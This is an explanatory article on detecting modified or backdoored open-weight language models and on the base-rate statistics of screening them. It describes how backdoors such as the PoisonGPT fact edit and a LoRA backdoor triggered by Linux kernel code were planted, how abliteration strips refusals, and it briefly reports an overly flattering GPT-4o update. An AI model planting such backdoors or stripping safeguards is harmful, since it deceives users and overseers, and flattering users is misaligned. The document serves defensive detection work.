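# Detecting modified AI models among a large population of unmodified ones

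## What a modified model is and what an inspector can see

The developer of an open-weight AI model lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine what the model does. People copy these models, train them further or compress them, and upload the results, mostly to Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. A few people change a model in ways that later users do not know about. Detecting modified models means finding those copies among all the others. The methods depend on what the inspector can access and what kind of change they are looking for.

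In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin made such a copy, which they describe in *PoisonGPT*. They downloaded GPT-J-6B, a language model from the research group EleutherAI, altered it to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, and uploaded it under the account name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the group's real name. The altered model still answered other questions correctly, and its accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful language, differed from the original's by 0.1%. ToxiGen has no questions about moon landings, so this small difference is only limited evidence that benchmarks miss such changes. But any benchmark that doesn't cover the altered fact could miss the change for the same reason.

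Light retraining can also change a model's behavior. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, cybersecurity lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear needed ten poisoned examples to make an open-weight model write code that attackers could exploit. It took her about an hour and cost less than $100.

### Weights and the ways people change them

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary, it computes the probability that it comes next. After "The first man who landed on the moon was", an unmodified model might give "Neil" a probability of 0.8 and "Yuri" 0.01, and an altered copy might swap the two probabilities. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Each layer of the model represents the text so far as lists of numbers and multiplies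 them by matrices of weights. Changing one matrix can shift every later probability, though most shifts are too small to change which token is picked.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. After each batch of examples, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens in those examples more probable. Full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight a little.

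A LoRA adapter achieves much the same with a small extra file. Training leaves the original matrices unchanged and adjusts only two thin matrices, whose product the user adds to the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which contains about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of width 16 needs only 131,072, or 1/128 as many. Most generative models on Hugging Face rely on such adapters, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025).

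Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. A simple 8-bit scheme divides the largest weight in a matrix by 127 to get a step size, then rounds every weight to a whole number of steps. If the largest weight is 0.508, the step is 0.004, and a weight of 0.0137 becomes 0.012. This rounding changes almost every number in the file but has little effect on the model's answers.

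Direct editing is meant to change a single fact in a model. Huynh and Hardouin used an algorithm called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Given a sentence, its subject and a new ending, ROME computes a change to one of the model's matrices that makes the new ending the likely one.

Other changes remove refusals. Developers train chat models to decline certain requests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning undoes this in any model, and that even fine-tuning with no harmful aim can bring out harmful behaviour. A quicker method, abliteration, estimates which direction in the model's internal activity corresponds to refusing and subtracts that direction from the matrices. Uploaders often advertise the result with tags, usually "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains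 in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

A backdoor, which some researchers call a trojan, is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Microsoft (2026) describes it as behaviour that is normal in most cases but changes under specific conditions. The term applies regardless of the technique used to plant the behaviour, and the trigger doesn't have to be an unusual word.

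In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used LoRA adapters to plant the same backdoor in five open-weight models. Each model fixed security bugs correctly in any project, but in files from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, it also inserted a harmless log message that stood in for an attack. Of the 2,500 training examples, 802 contained the inserted line. Another 787 showed the same bugs without the line in other C code, including other operating-system kernels, which taught the models to insert it only in Linux kernel files. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics processor and cost about $30.

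In testing, every model inserted the line in all 613 kernel prompts and in none of the 328 others. Mada works for a company that sells AI security tools. The test prompts were bug fixes like those in the training data, so everyday use might reveal the backdoor more often. Zero in 328 is also consistent with the line appearing in nearly 1% of responses to non-kernel prompts. Still, a reviewer who sampled a few dozen patches from a web project would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

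A downloaded model also contains files and fields other than weights, and attackers have used them. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a malicious repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and infected Windows machines through a loader script. Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) describes campaigns that put hidden instructions in the chat template, a small program that formats the conversation before the model reads it. The harm lay outside the weights in both cases, so no analysis of the weights would have found it.

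### Changed, derived or harmful

People often confuse three questions in which "unmodified" means different things: whether a model has changed at all, what it was derived from, and whether the change is harmful.

Here, a model counts as unmodified only if it is identical to a trusted release, number for number. If the developer has published a file hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, an inspector can check this by comparing hashes. Even a quantised copy fails this test. A match proves only that the copy is faithful. If the release contains a backdoor, an exact copy will pass every test for change and still carry the backdoor. Anthropic, an AI company, planted backdoors by putting a few hundred poisoned documents in the original training data, and the attack worked about equally well in models from 600 million to 13 billion weights.

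For the question of descent, an unmodified model is one trained from scratch. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) defines a derived model as one that takes another model's weights and adds training, quantisation or merging (combining the weights of several models). Sharing only an architecture or code does not count. The uploader's own account is weak evidence of descent. Fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name their parent, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, and Cisco, the networking company, warns that uploaders can fake the documentation. Weights are harder to disguise, and *Witness Overlap* (2026) tested a method that reads them to tell parent from child. When it could use all the available comparison models, the method found the root of each of three families and the right direction for all 37 parent-child links, even after 8-bit rounding of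 every model.

Harm is the hardest of the three to define. Here an unmodified model is one without the harmful behaviour, however much honest fine-tuning it has had. Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that a prompt beginning "Respond Spanish:" makes an ordinary model answer in Spanish, which is mechanically much like a trigger setting off a backdoor. Language models have almost endless responses of this kind, so a search for anything trigger-like will produce many false alarms. They conclude that a defender has to know what the attacker wanted. That seems right for the inspector they have in mind, who has the suspect model's weights but not its training data. An inspector who also has the original model can check which of these responses are new.

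A model can also develop a trojan-like weakness without an attacker. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes "natural" trojans, which are accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, that an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger.

The answers come apart in practice:

| Model | Changed from its release? | Derived from another model? | Harmful? |
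|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit copy of a sound release | Yes | Yes | No |
| Honest fine-tune for medical questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Gagarin copy of GPT-J-6B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Original release trained on poisoned documents | No | No | Yes |

Most altered models in a public repository resemble the first two rows. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) counted 146 derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1 model over five generations. Of the base model's eighteen direct children, five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantised copies. Alibaba says its Qwen models have more than 300,000 derivatives (Fortune, 2026). A test that flags every change would flag practically all of them. If 300 were harmful, the test's precision (the share of flags that are correct) would be one in a thousand, and the inspector would know no more than before the test.

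### What the inspector holds

An inspector is best placed when they have both the suspect model's weights and the reference model, which is the trusted original. They can then subtract one set of weights from the other, or give both models the same prompt and compare their next-token probabilities. Choosing the right reference is difficult. If the suspect model is five generations removed from the base model, comparing the two mixes the last uploader's changes with those of earlier uploaders, most of which are benign.

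An inspector who has only the weights must judge the suspect model in isolation. They can look for unusual statistics in the weight matrices, or run the model and search for inputs that trigger strange behaviour. The US intelligence research agency IARPA built its TrojAI programme around inspecting finished models because, as Reese and colleagues explain, many organisations get their models from outside suppliers and see little or none of the training data. Hughes and colleagues add that a careful attacker would have deleted the poisoned samples from that data anyway.

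Customers of a commercial service see only the text it returns and sometimes the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The provider can also replace the model without changing its name. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found the update excessively flattering. They rightly count this ability to withdraw a model as a safety advantage of closed models, but it also means that an outsider's test result may describe a model no longer in use. Providers also filter inputs and outputs, so answers can change while the weights stay the same.

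### The weight difference, its rank and its singular values

An inspector who has a reference model starts from the weight difference, which is the suspect's weights minus the reference model's, matrix by matrix. Suppose a small matrix has rows (1.0, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.8) in the reference and rows (1.1, 0.7) and (0.5, 1.2) in the suspect. The difference has rows (0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4). The second row is twice the first, so the difference has only one independent row. The number of independent rows is called the rank, so this difference has rank 1. If the suspect's rows were instead (1.3, 0.5) and (0.3, 1.2), the difference would have rows (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.4). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank would be 2.

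Singular values also show how strong the change is in each direction. A matrix multiplies the length of an input vector by a factor that depends on the vector's direction. The largest factor is the first singular value, and the largest factor for inputs at right angles to that direction is the second. In the rank-1 example, the input (1, 2) comes out as (0.5, 1.0), half as long, and the input (2, −1) comes out as zero, so the singular values are 0.5 and 0. In the rank-2 example they are 0.4 and 0.3. The two changes are equally large by the usual measure, the sum of the squared entries, which is 0.25 for each, but the singular values show that the first suspect's change is entirely in one direction.

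The change to a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix has 4,096 singular values, and their pattern is a clue to how someone made it. An adapter of width 16 leaves at most 16 of them above zero. A ROME edit or the subtraction of a single refusal direction leaves one. Full fine-tuning and quantisation spread the change over nearly all of them. Uploaders often combine these steps, and rounding an edited model adds thousands of small nonzero singular values that may hide the one from the edit. Low rank doesn't show intent, since Mada's backdoor and an adapter that improves a model's French are both low-rank changes. With so many legitimate adapters in circulation, low rank alone is not grounds for suspicion.

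### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors reduce their evidence to one score per model and flag every model that scores above a threshold. For example, five modified models might score 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and five clean ones 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags four of the five modified models, a true positive rate of 80%, and one of the five clean ones, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive but lowers the true positive rate to 60%. Because both rates depend on the threshold, researchers often report AUC, a single figure that summarizes performance across all thresholds.

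Cisco's Model Provenance Kit is a free tool that tests whether two models share an origin. It compares the models' configurations and, if those are inconclusive, their weights, then produces a score between 0 and 1, with a threshold of 0.70 for a match. A match means the models are related, but doesn't show whether either is harmful. Cisco tested the tool on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs and counted four errors, all involving drastic rebuilding, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers. If all four were related pairs that the tool missed, as that description implies, its true positive rate was 51 in 55, or 93%, and its false positive rate was zero. But 56 unrelated pairs is a small sample. A tool that wrongly matched 5% of unrelated pairs would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on all 56.

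## How low prevalence fills a detector's alarms with clean models

Suppose an inspector screens 1,000,000 models, of which 1,000 are modified, with a detector that flags 95% of modified models and 1% of clean ones. The detector flags 950 of the modified models and 9,990 of the 999,000 clean ones. Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are correct, a precision of 8.7%. On a test set of 50 modified and 50 clean models, the same detector would have a precision of about 99%.

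The detector has the same error rates in both cases, but prevalence, the share of modified models in the population, is 0.1% in the first and 50% in the second. The 0.1% is an assumption. Later sections on public repositories and commercial services give measured figures.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

Call the prevalence P, the true positive rate T and the false positive rate F. A model picked at random has a probability of P × T of being both modified and flagged, and a probability of (1 − P) × F of being both clean and flagged. Every flagged model belongs to one of these two groups, so:

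precision = (P × T) / (P × T + (1 − P) × F)

This is Bayes' rule applied to screening. In the example, the numerator is 0.00095 and the denominator is 0.01094, which gives 8.7% again. The table varies the false positive rate and keeps the population and the true positive rate fixed.

| False positive rate | Modified models flagged | Clean models flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
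| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 950 | about 100 | 90.5% |

The same rule is simpler in terms of odds. Among flagged models, the ratio of modified to clean is P/(1 − P) multiplied by T/F. Here that is 1/999 × 95, or about 1 to 10.5. Raising the true positive rate helps very little, because T is already 95% and can't go above 100%. A detector that caught all 1,000 modified models would still have a precision of only 9.1%. The false positive rate can fall a hundredfold, which would improve the odds by the same factor.

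The detector's alarms are unreliable, but it is still quite good at clearing models. Of the 989,060 models it leaves unflagged, 50 are modified, or about 1 in 20,000. However, a random model had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being modified before the test.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect by applying one detector to real market data. The detector treated each sudden move in a US stock-index future as a sign of an economic announcement. On the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, all of which had an announcement, all 126 detections were correct. On the first Fridays of the month, 82% of which had a jobs report, 11 of 122 detections were false. On a wider set of business days, about 10% of which had an inflation release, 487 of 596 detections were false.

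Precision on the third set was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that Bayes' rule predicted and far below the 95.5% average of the first two results. The prediction is a fair test of the rule because Huang and colleagues derived the false positive rate, 36%, from the mathematics of random price movements instead of measuring it in the same data.

The 36% was so high because the detector's threshold was ten standard deviations of a one-second price change, but the detector applied it to two-minute changes, which are typically eleven times larger. The Federal Reserve dates could not have exposed this mistake because they all had announcements. Huang and colleagues conclude that validation at high prevalence provides almost no evidence about performance at low prevalence. That is true when nearly everything in the test set is positive, but a test set that is half clean can measure the false positive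 rate well if it contains enough clean models.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before anyone screened AI models. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied Bayes' rule to programs that search a computer network's logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition it tests for is. If a disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, a person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

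Axelsson imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions. Each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so the prevalence is 2 in 100,000 records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% at that rate, 58% of its alarms are real. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, at most about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system, and that engineers should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect to find.

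A detector's usefulness also depends on how carefully people check its alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but research on power stations and factories suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. If the same is true of people reviewing flagged models, a detector with a precision of 8.7% could lead to fewer modified models being caught than its detection rate suggests, because reviewers would stop checking its flags carefully, including the correct ones.

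When Axelsson compared published detectors with the requirement, several had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. These included all the anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual. Some signature-based detectors, which look for known attacks, came close to meeting the requirement. The nearest equivalent for AI models is a list of hashes of known malicious files, which produces almost no false alarms, but changing a single weight evades it.

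The weakest part of the calculation is the base rate, which Axelsson assumed rather than measured. The base rate also depends on what counts as one case. Axelsson grouped ten log records into one event, and a different grouping would have given different numbers. For AI models, the natural unit is one uploaded model, but a search for related models may compare every pair, and a million models form about 500 billion pairs.

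Two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found the problem largely unsolved. Erbacher applied a false positive rate of 0.37%, which was good for the field, to a recorded traffic volume of 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour, and got roughly 442,700 false alarms an hour. At 12 alerts per analyst per hour, the site would need about 36,900 analysts on every shift.

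No organisation would examine packets one at a time, so the staffing figure is best read as an illustration of scale. Erbacher accepted that analysing whole sessions is less problematic. He found that nobody had validated others' claim that analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance, and he urged researchers to study false positives as closely as detections. This advice also suits model repositories, where many false alarms probably share a cause. If a detector misclassifies one popular quantisation method as tampering, a single correction may remove thousands of flags.

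Erbacher also found that researchers used "false alarm rate" for several different quantities. Some meant the share of clean cases flagged, some the share of flags that were wrong, and some the share of real attacks missed. For the detector at the start of this section, those figures are 1%, 91% and 5%. A reader who sees a false alarm rate of 1% in a paper on modified models should therefore check whether it is a share of the clean models, the flagged models or the modified models.

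### The ROC curve and AUC

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen modified model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect detector.

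In the previous section's example of five modified and five clean models, there are 25 ways to pair a modified model with a clean one. The modified model has the higher score in 23 of them, so the AUC is 0.92. Adding a million clean models with the same mix of scores would not change the AUC, but precision would fall sharply.

AUC also hides where on the curve a detector makes its mistakes. Imagine two detectors screening the population of a million:

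- Detector A scores every modified model above 98% of the clean models and below the other 2%.
- Detector B scores 960 of the modified models above every clean model, and scatters the other 40 at random among the clean ones.

Both detectors have an AUC of 0.98. With detector A, any threshold low enough to catch one modified model also flags 19,980 clean ones, so precision never rises above 4.8%. With detector B, the inspector can find 960 modified models with no false alarms. The two detectors would be hard to tell apart on a test set of fifty clean and fifty modified models, because the 2% of clean models that detector A scores above every modified one would amount to one model.

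For rare targets, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend replacing the ROC curve with a plot of precision against the true positive rate, also called recall. In one of their examples, a classifier with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40% has a precision of 0.6 on ten positives and ten negatives, but 0.33 on five positives and fifteen negatives. An ROC plot would look the same for both. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for image analysis, gives a simulated case with a rare target in which AUC is 0.95 but average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve, is only 0.32.

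Not everyone agrees that the precision-recall curve is better. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) considers a detector that mistakenly ranks a clean model just above a modified one. It proves that correcting this mistake raises AUC by the same amount wherever the pair sits in the ranking, but raises the area under the precision-recall curve more when the pair is near the top. The choice between the two measures therefore depends on which mistakes matter to the user, and the rarity of modified models is not by itself a reason to prefer either.

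This is a good objection to a blanket rule, but here it supports looking at the top of the ranking. Inspectors of a large repository can examine only a small share of it, so a mistake at rank 10 wastes their time, unlike one at rank 500,000. McDermott and colleagues also warn that the precision-recall area favours subgroups in which the target is common. A developer who tunes a detector to maximise that area could produce one that works mainly on the model families that attackers modify most often.

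The most useful figure for screening is the true positive rate at a false positive rate the inspector can tolerate, such as 0.01%. Researchers in other fields often omit this kind of result too. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), major validation studies of pretrial risk assessments typically report AUC but rarely the precision at the threshold in use. For AI models, the figure is also hard to measure, because confirming a false positive rate of 0.01% takes a very large number of clean models.

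### Zero false alarms in a small sample

Many detectors raise no false alarms at all when their developers test them. How much this proves depends on the number of clean models in the test. If the true false positive rate is F, the chance that n independent clean models all pass is (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times. The usual upper bound is the value of F at which this chance falls to 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the solution:

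upper 95% bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The approximation 3/n is close when there are more than about thirty cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons whose operations have so far had no complications.

| Clean models tested, none flagged | Upper 95% bound on the false positive rate | False alarms among 999,000 clean models at that rate |
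|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | about 527,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | about 58,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 100 |

A perfect score on fifty clean models is therefore compatible with a precision anywhere from 1.6% to 100% in the population of a million, assuming the detector still catches 950 modified models. The true false-positive rate may well be far below the bound, but the test can't show that it is.

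An inspector may still want a single best estimate of precision. *The First Positive* (2022) discusses the same difficulty for a new genetic test that has never produced a false positive, and describes a Bayesian solution: start with a distribution of beliefs about the false positive rate, then update it with the data. Suppose the inspector initially treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After fifty clean models pass, the chance that the next clean one triggers an alarm is 1 in 52, and the first flag in the population of a million has a 4.7% chance of being correct. If another inspector had good reason to expect a rate of around 0.1%, with as much confidence as a thousand earlier passes would justify, the first flag would have a 50% chance of being correct. Both inspectors have seen the same fifty results, so most of the difference comes from what they believed beforehand.

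Both calculations assume that the clean test models are a random sample of the clean models the detector will be run on, which is seldom true. Fifty fine-tunes of one base model with the same training settings are so similar that they may provide little more information than a handful of varied models.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows that training settings can affect how often a detector flags clean models. Khilar's detector looks for traces of a backdoor in the weight difference between a suspect and its base model. When the suspects' training recipe differed from that of the models used for calibration, the detector flagged two of six clean models. After Khilar rescaled the weight differences to a typical size, it flagged none of the six, but that result is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 39%. On a public repository, where uploaders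 use many different recipes, a detector may encounter many more such mismatches.

### A second test on the flagged models

Inspectors can raise precision by testing the flagged models again. Suppose the second test has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% on these models. It flags 855 of the 950 modified models that the first test flagged and about 100 of the 9,990 clean ones. Precision rises from 8.7% to 89.5% because the second test multiplies the ratio of modified to clean models among those flagged by 90.

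Requiring a model to fail both tests lowers the overall detection rate for modified models from 95% to 85.5%. But the second test can be slow and expensive, because it has to cover only 1.1% of the population. An inspector might read the weights of all one million models and run only the 10,940 that look suspicious.

The calculation assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently, so that a clean model flagged by the first is no more likely than any other clean model to be flagged by the second. This assumption often fails. For example, both tests might react to unusually heavy fine-tuning. If the second test flags 10% of the clean models that the first one flagged, 999 false alarms remain and precision is 46%. If it flags half of them, precision is under 15%, a small improvement for a test that also misses 95 modified models the first one caught. An inspector should therefore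 measure the second test's false positive rate on clean models that the first has already flagged, because the rate on clean models in general doesn't measure how often the two tests flag the same ones.

Combining many weak signals carries a similar risk. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that checks each person for 1,000 indicators, each of which matches an innocent person 0.5% of the time. An innocent person has about a 3 in 10^35 chance of matching fifteen indicators chosen in advance. But a system that flags anyone who matches any fifteen of the thousand will flag about 226 of every million innocent people.

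In a population of a million models, 226 false alarms would be an excellent result if the system also caught 950 modified models, giving a precision of about 80%. It would be a poor result if only ten models were modified. The greater danger is that the figure of 226 assumes the indicators are independent, and a thousand statistics computed from the same weights won't be. If the indicators came in 100 groups of ten that always matched together, two matching groups would be enough to pass the threshold, and false alarms would rise from 226 to about 90,000 per million models.

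### Review budgets and the cost of mistakes

An inspector with limited time can skip the threshold and review the highest-scoring models until the time runs out. Saito and Rehmsmeier call this early retrieval and say it is practical when examining every flagged case would be too expensive. If one reviewer needs a working day per model, reviewing the 10,940 models flagged in the first test would take nearly fifty years.

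If reviewers have time to check only 500 models, a detector's usefulness depends on how many modified models it ranks in the top 500. A random selection of 500 would include a modified model about 40% of the time. Detectors A and B both have an AUC of 0.98, but B's top 500 would all be modified, while A's would all be clean, making A worse than random selection.

Ranking works without a known false positive rate, but the scores must be comparable across models. If large or heavily trained models score higher for reasons unrelated to modification, they will take up the whole review budget. Khilar's rescaling is one attempt to address this. Ranking also gives no assurance that the unreviewed models are unmodified.

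When the budget is flexible, the inspector can set the threshold by comparing what the two kinds of mistake cost. Suppose a model has probability p of being modified. Leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is worthwhile when:

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

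If a miss is a hundred times as harmful as a false alarm, the inspector should flag any model with more than about a 1% chance of being modified. By the same reasoning, the list with 8.7% precision is worth reviewing as a whole if a miss is more than 10.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. That ratio seems plausible when a flag leads to a short manual check and the model has many users. It is much harder to justify when a flag leads to automatic deletion, because the site would remove more than ten clean models for every modified one.

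*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) warns against confusing how rare something is with how serious it is. A modification may be trivial or dangerous whether it is rare or common. Low prevalence also doesn't justify ignoring alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive when most are false, but ignoring them makes the detector useless.

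### Estimating prevalence from the share flagged

A researcher may want to know how many modified models a repository contains without identifying each one. The share that a detector flags is a misleading answer. In the running example it is 1.094%, nearly eleven times the true prevalence. The Rogan-Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978, corrects for the detector's errors. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the two sources of flags. If Q is the share flagged, then Q = P × T + (1 − P) × F, and solving for P gives:

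estimated prevalence = (Q − F) / (T − F)

With the correct error rates, this is (0.01094 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01), or 0.1%, which is the true prevalence. Now suppose the researcher's figure for the false positive rate is off by a tenth of a percentage point. If the true rate is 1% but the researcher uses 1.1%, the numerator is negative and the estimate falls just below zero. If the researcher uses 0.9%, the estimate is 0.21%, about twice the true prevalence.

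Screening more models doesn't fix this, because the uncertainty is in the false positive rate. Measuring a rate near 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 38,000 clean models. Even then, the margin of error is as large as the prevalence. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that most of the confidence intervals it considers treat the error rates as known, so a published interval may be much narrower than it should be.

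The same problem occurs in medical surveys. Edwards and colleagues analyze a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The study that validated the test had included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a prevalence anywhere from almost zero to twice the uncorrected figure.

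A better-known case is the 2020 survey of Covid-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) reanalysed the survey and found that if the test's false positive rate was near the measured 0.5%, between 0.4% and 1.8% of people had antibodies. With a high enough false positive rate, the results were consistent with nobody having them. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, recommend carrying the uncertainty about the false positive and false negative rates through to the final estimate, and letting both rates vary between studies. For a detector of modified models, that would mean letting the rates vary between base models and training recipes.

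The formula also fails when a detector flags nothing, because with Q at zero it returns zero or less whatever the true prevalence is. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), an automatic quality check on an AI agent that takes food orders flagged none of 100 conversations, though human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

If reviewers can reliably tell which flagged models are modified, they can estimate the total number of modified models without knowing the false positive rate. Suppose they confirm 950 modified models among the 10,940 flags, and the detector is known to catch 95% of modified models. The estimated total is then 950 / 0.95, or 1,000. A small error in the true positive rate changes this estimate only slightly. If the rate were 90%, the estimate would be 1,056. However, the true positive rate has to hold for the modifications that attackers really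 use, and researchers usually measure it on modified models they have made themselves.

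## The TrojAI competitions on labelled collections of models

A tester needs many models whose history they know to measure how often a backdoor detector is wrong. IARPA's TrojAI programme began building such a collection in 2020 and ran a series of competitions on it. IARPA paid teams led by ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International to write detectors, which NIST, the US standards institute, tested with three other laboratories. The programme's web page, IARPA's *TrojAI*, describes an example of a backdoor in a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing but labels anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

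In these competitions, the testers trained the modified models to contain a backdoor and the clean models without one. There were 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, according to the programme's final report by Reese and colleagues. The first rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds added models that judge the sentiment of a text, answer questions, locate objects in pictures, play simple games or recognise malware, and finally language models with up to 9 billion weights.

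The testers divided the models in most rounds into three sets. They published the training set with its labels so that teams could develop detectors on it. They kept the test set on NIST's own machines, because the programme was meant to produce automatic detectors and people with access to the test models could have examined them by hand. A team could submit its detector as a packaged program about every twelve hours. NIST ran it without internet access and posted the score on a public leaderboard. The third set, the holdout, also stayed secret. The testers used it to check whether a team had gradually fitted its detector to the test set through repeated submissions.

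The training sets shrank over time, from 1,000 models in the first image round (June 2020) to 120 in a malware round (December 2022) and 12 in a language-model round (April 2024). Some later rounds gave the teams only one clean and one backdoored model. The testers wanted to see whether a detector could adapt to a new kind of model from a single example of each, since a real inspector rarely has hundreds. One of the more successful methods trained several "student" models to imitate the suspect model and then compared their weights with the suspect model's. The differences were larger when the suspect model contained a backdoor.

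### Why the main score changed

NIST first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises a detector more heavily the less probability it assigned to the right answer. If a detector gives a clean model a 90% probability of containing a backdoor, the penalty is −ln(0.1), or 2.3. At 99.99% the penalty is 9.2, and at 100% it is infinite. In the August 2020 image round, one team's detector had an AUC of 0.71, so it was somewhat able to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, far worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by assigning 50% to every model.

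Teams learned to cap their probabilities to avoid the largest penalties. This improved their scores without improving detection, and it took up much of their time. NIST therefore made AUC the main score, because it depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

That was a sensible choice for comparing methods, but it removed the incentive to produce accurate probabilities, which an inspector needs to weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a miss. Even a well-calibrated TrojAI detector would need a correction for prevalence. Evidence that gives a 95% probability of a backdoor in a collection where half the models have one gives only 1.9% where one model in a thousand does.

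### Statistics of the weights

Weight analysis classifies a model without running it. The International Computer Science Institute's version computes the minimum, maximum, mean and spread of each layer's weights, several measures of their overall size, and sometimes their largest singular values. The team then trains an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest (many decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote), on these numbers from the labelled models and uses it to classify new models.

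It isn't obvious why this should work. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average size of the weight matrices didn't help detect backdoored models in a TrojAI image round, although one might expect such models to have larger weights because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. A random forest that used the sizes of the individual matrices was right about 64% of the time. So the backdoor left a trace in the pattern of sizes across layers, but nobody had predicted what the pattern would be.

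A team at the University of California San Diego explained one kind of trace more clearly. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each class. If a trigger sends every image to one class, the network has to assign to that class both its own images and any other image with the trigger. That class's row therefore tends to have unusually large positive weights. The team added up the weights in each row and used a standard test for a single outlier. This method needs few or no labelled models, but it works only for backdoors that redirect all classes to one target, and only in networks whose last layer receives no negative inputs.

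The table gives AUCs for seven consecutive rounds. Reese and colleagues report those for weight statistics and for trigger inversion, which searches for the trigger. The linear classifier is by Huster and colleagues. A dash means they list no result.

| Round and task | Models in test set | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, PDF malware | 120 | 0.99 | – | – |
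| 13, object detection | 185 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, game playing | 238 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 240 | 0.95 | 0.97 | – |
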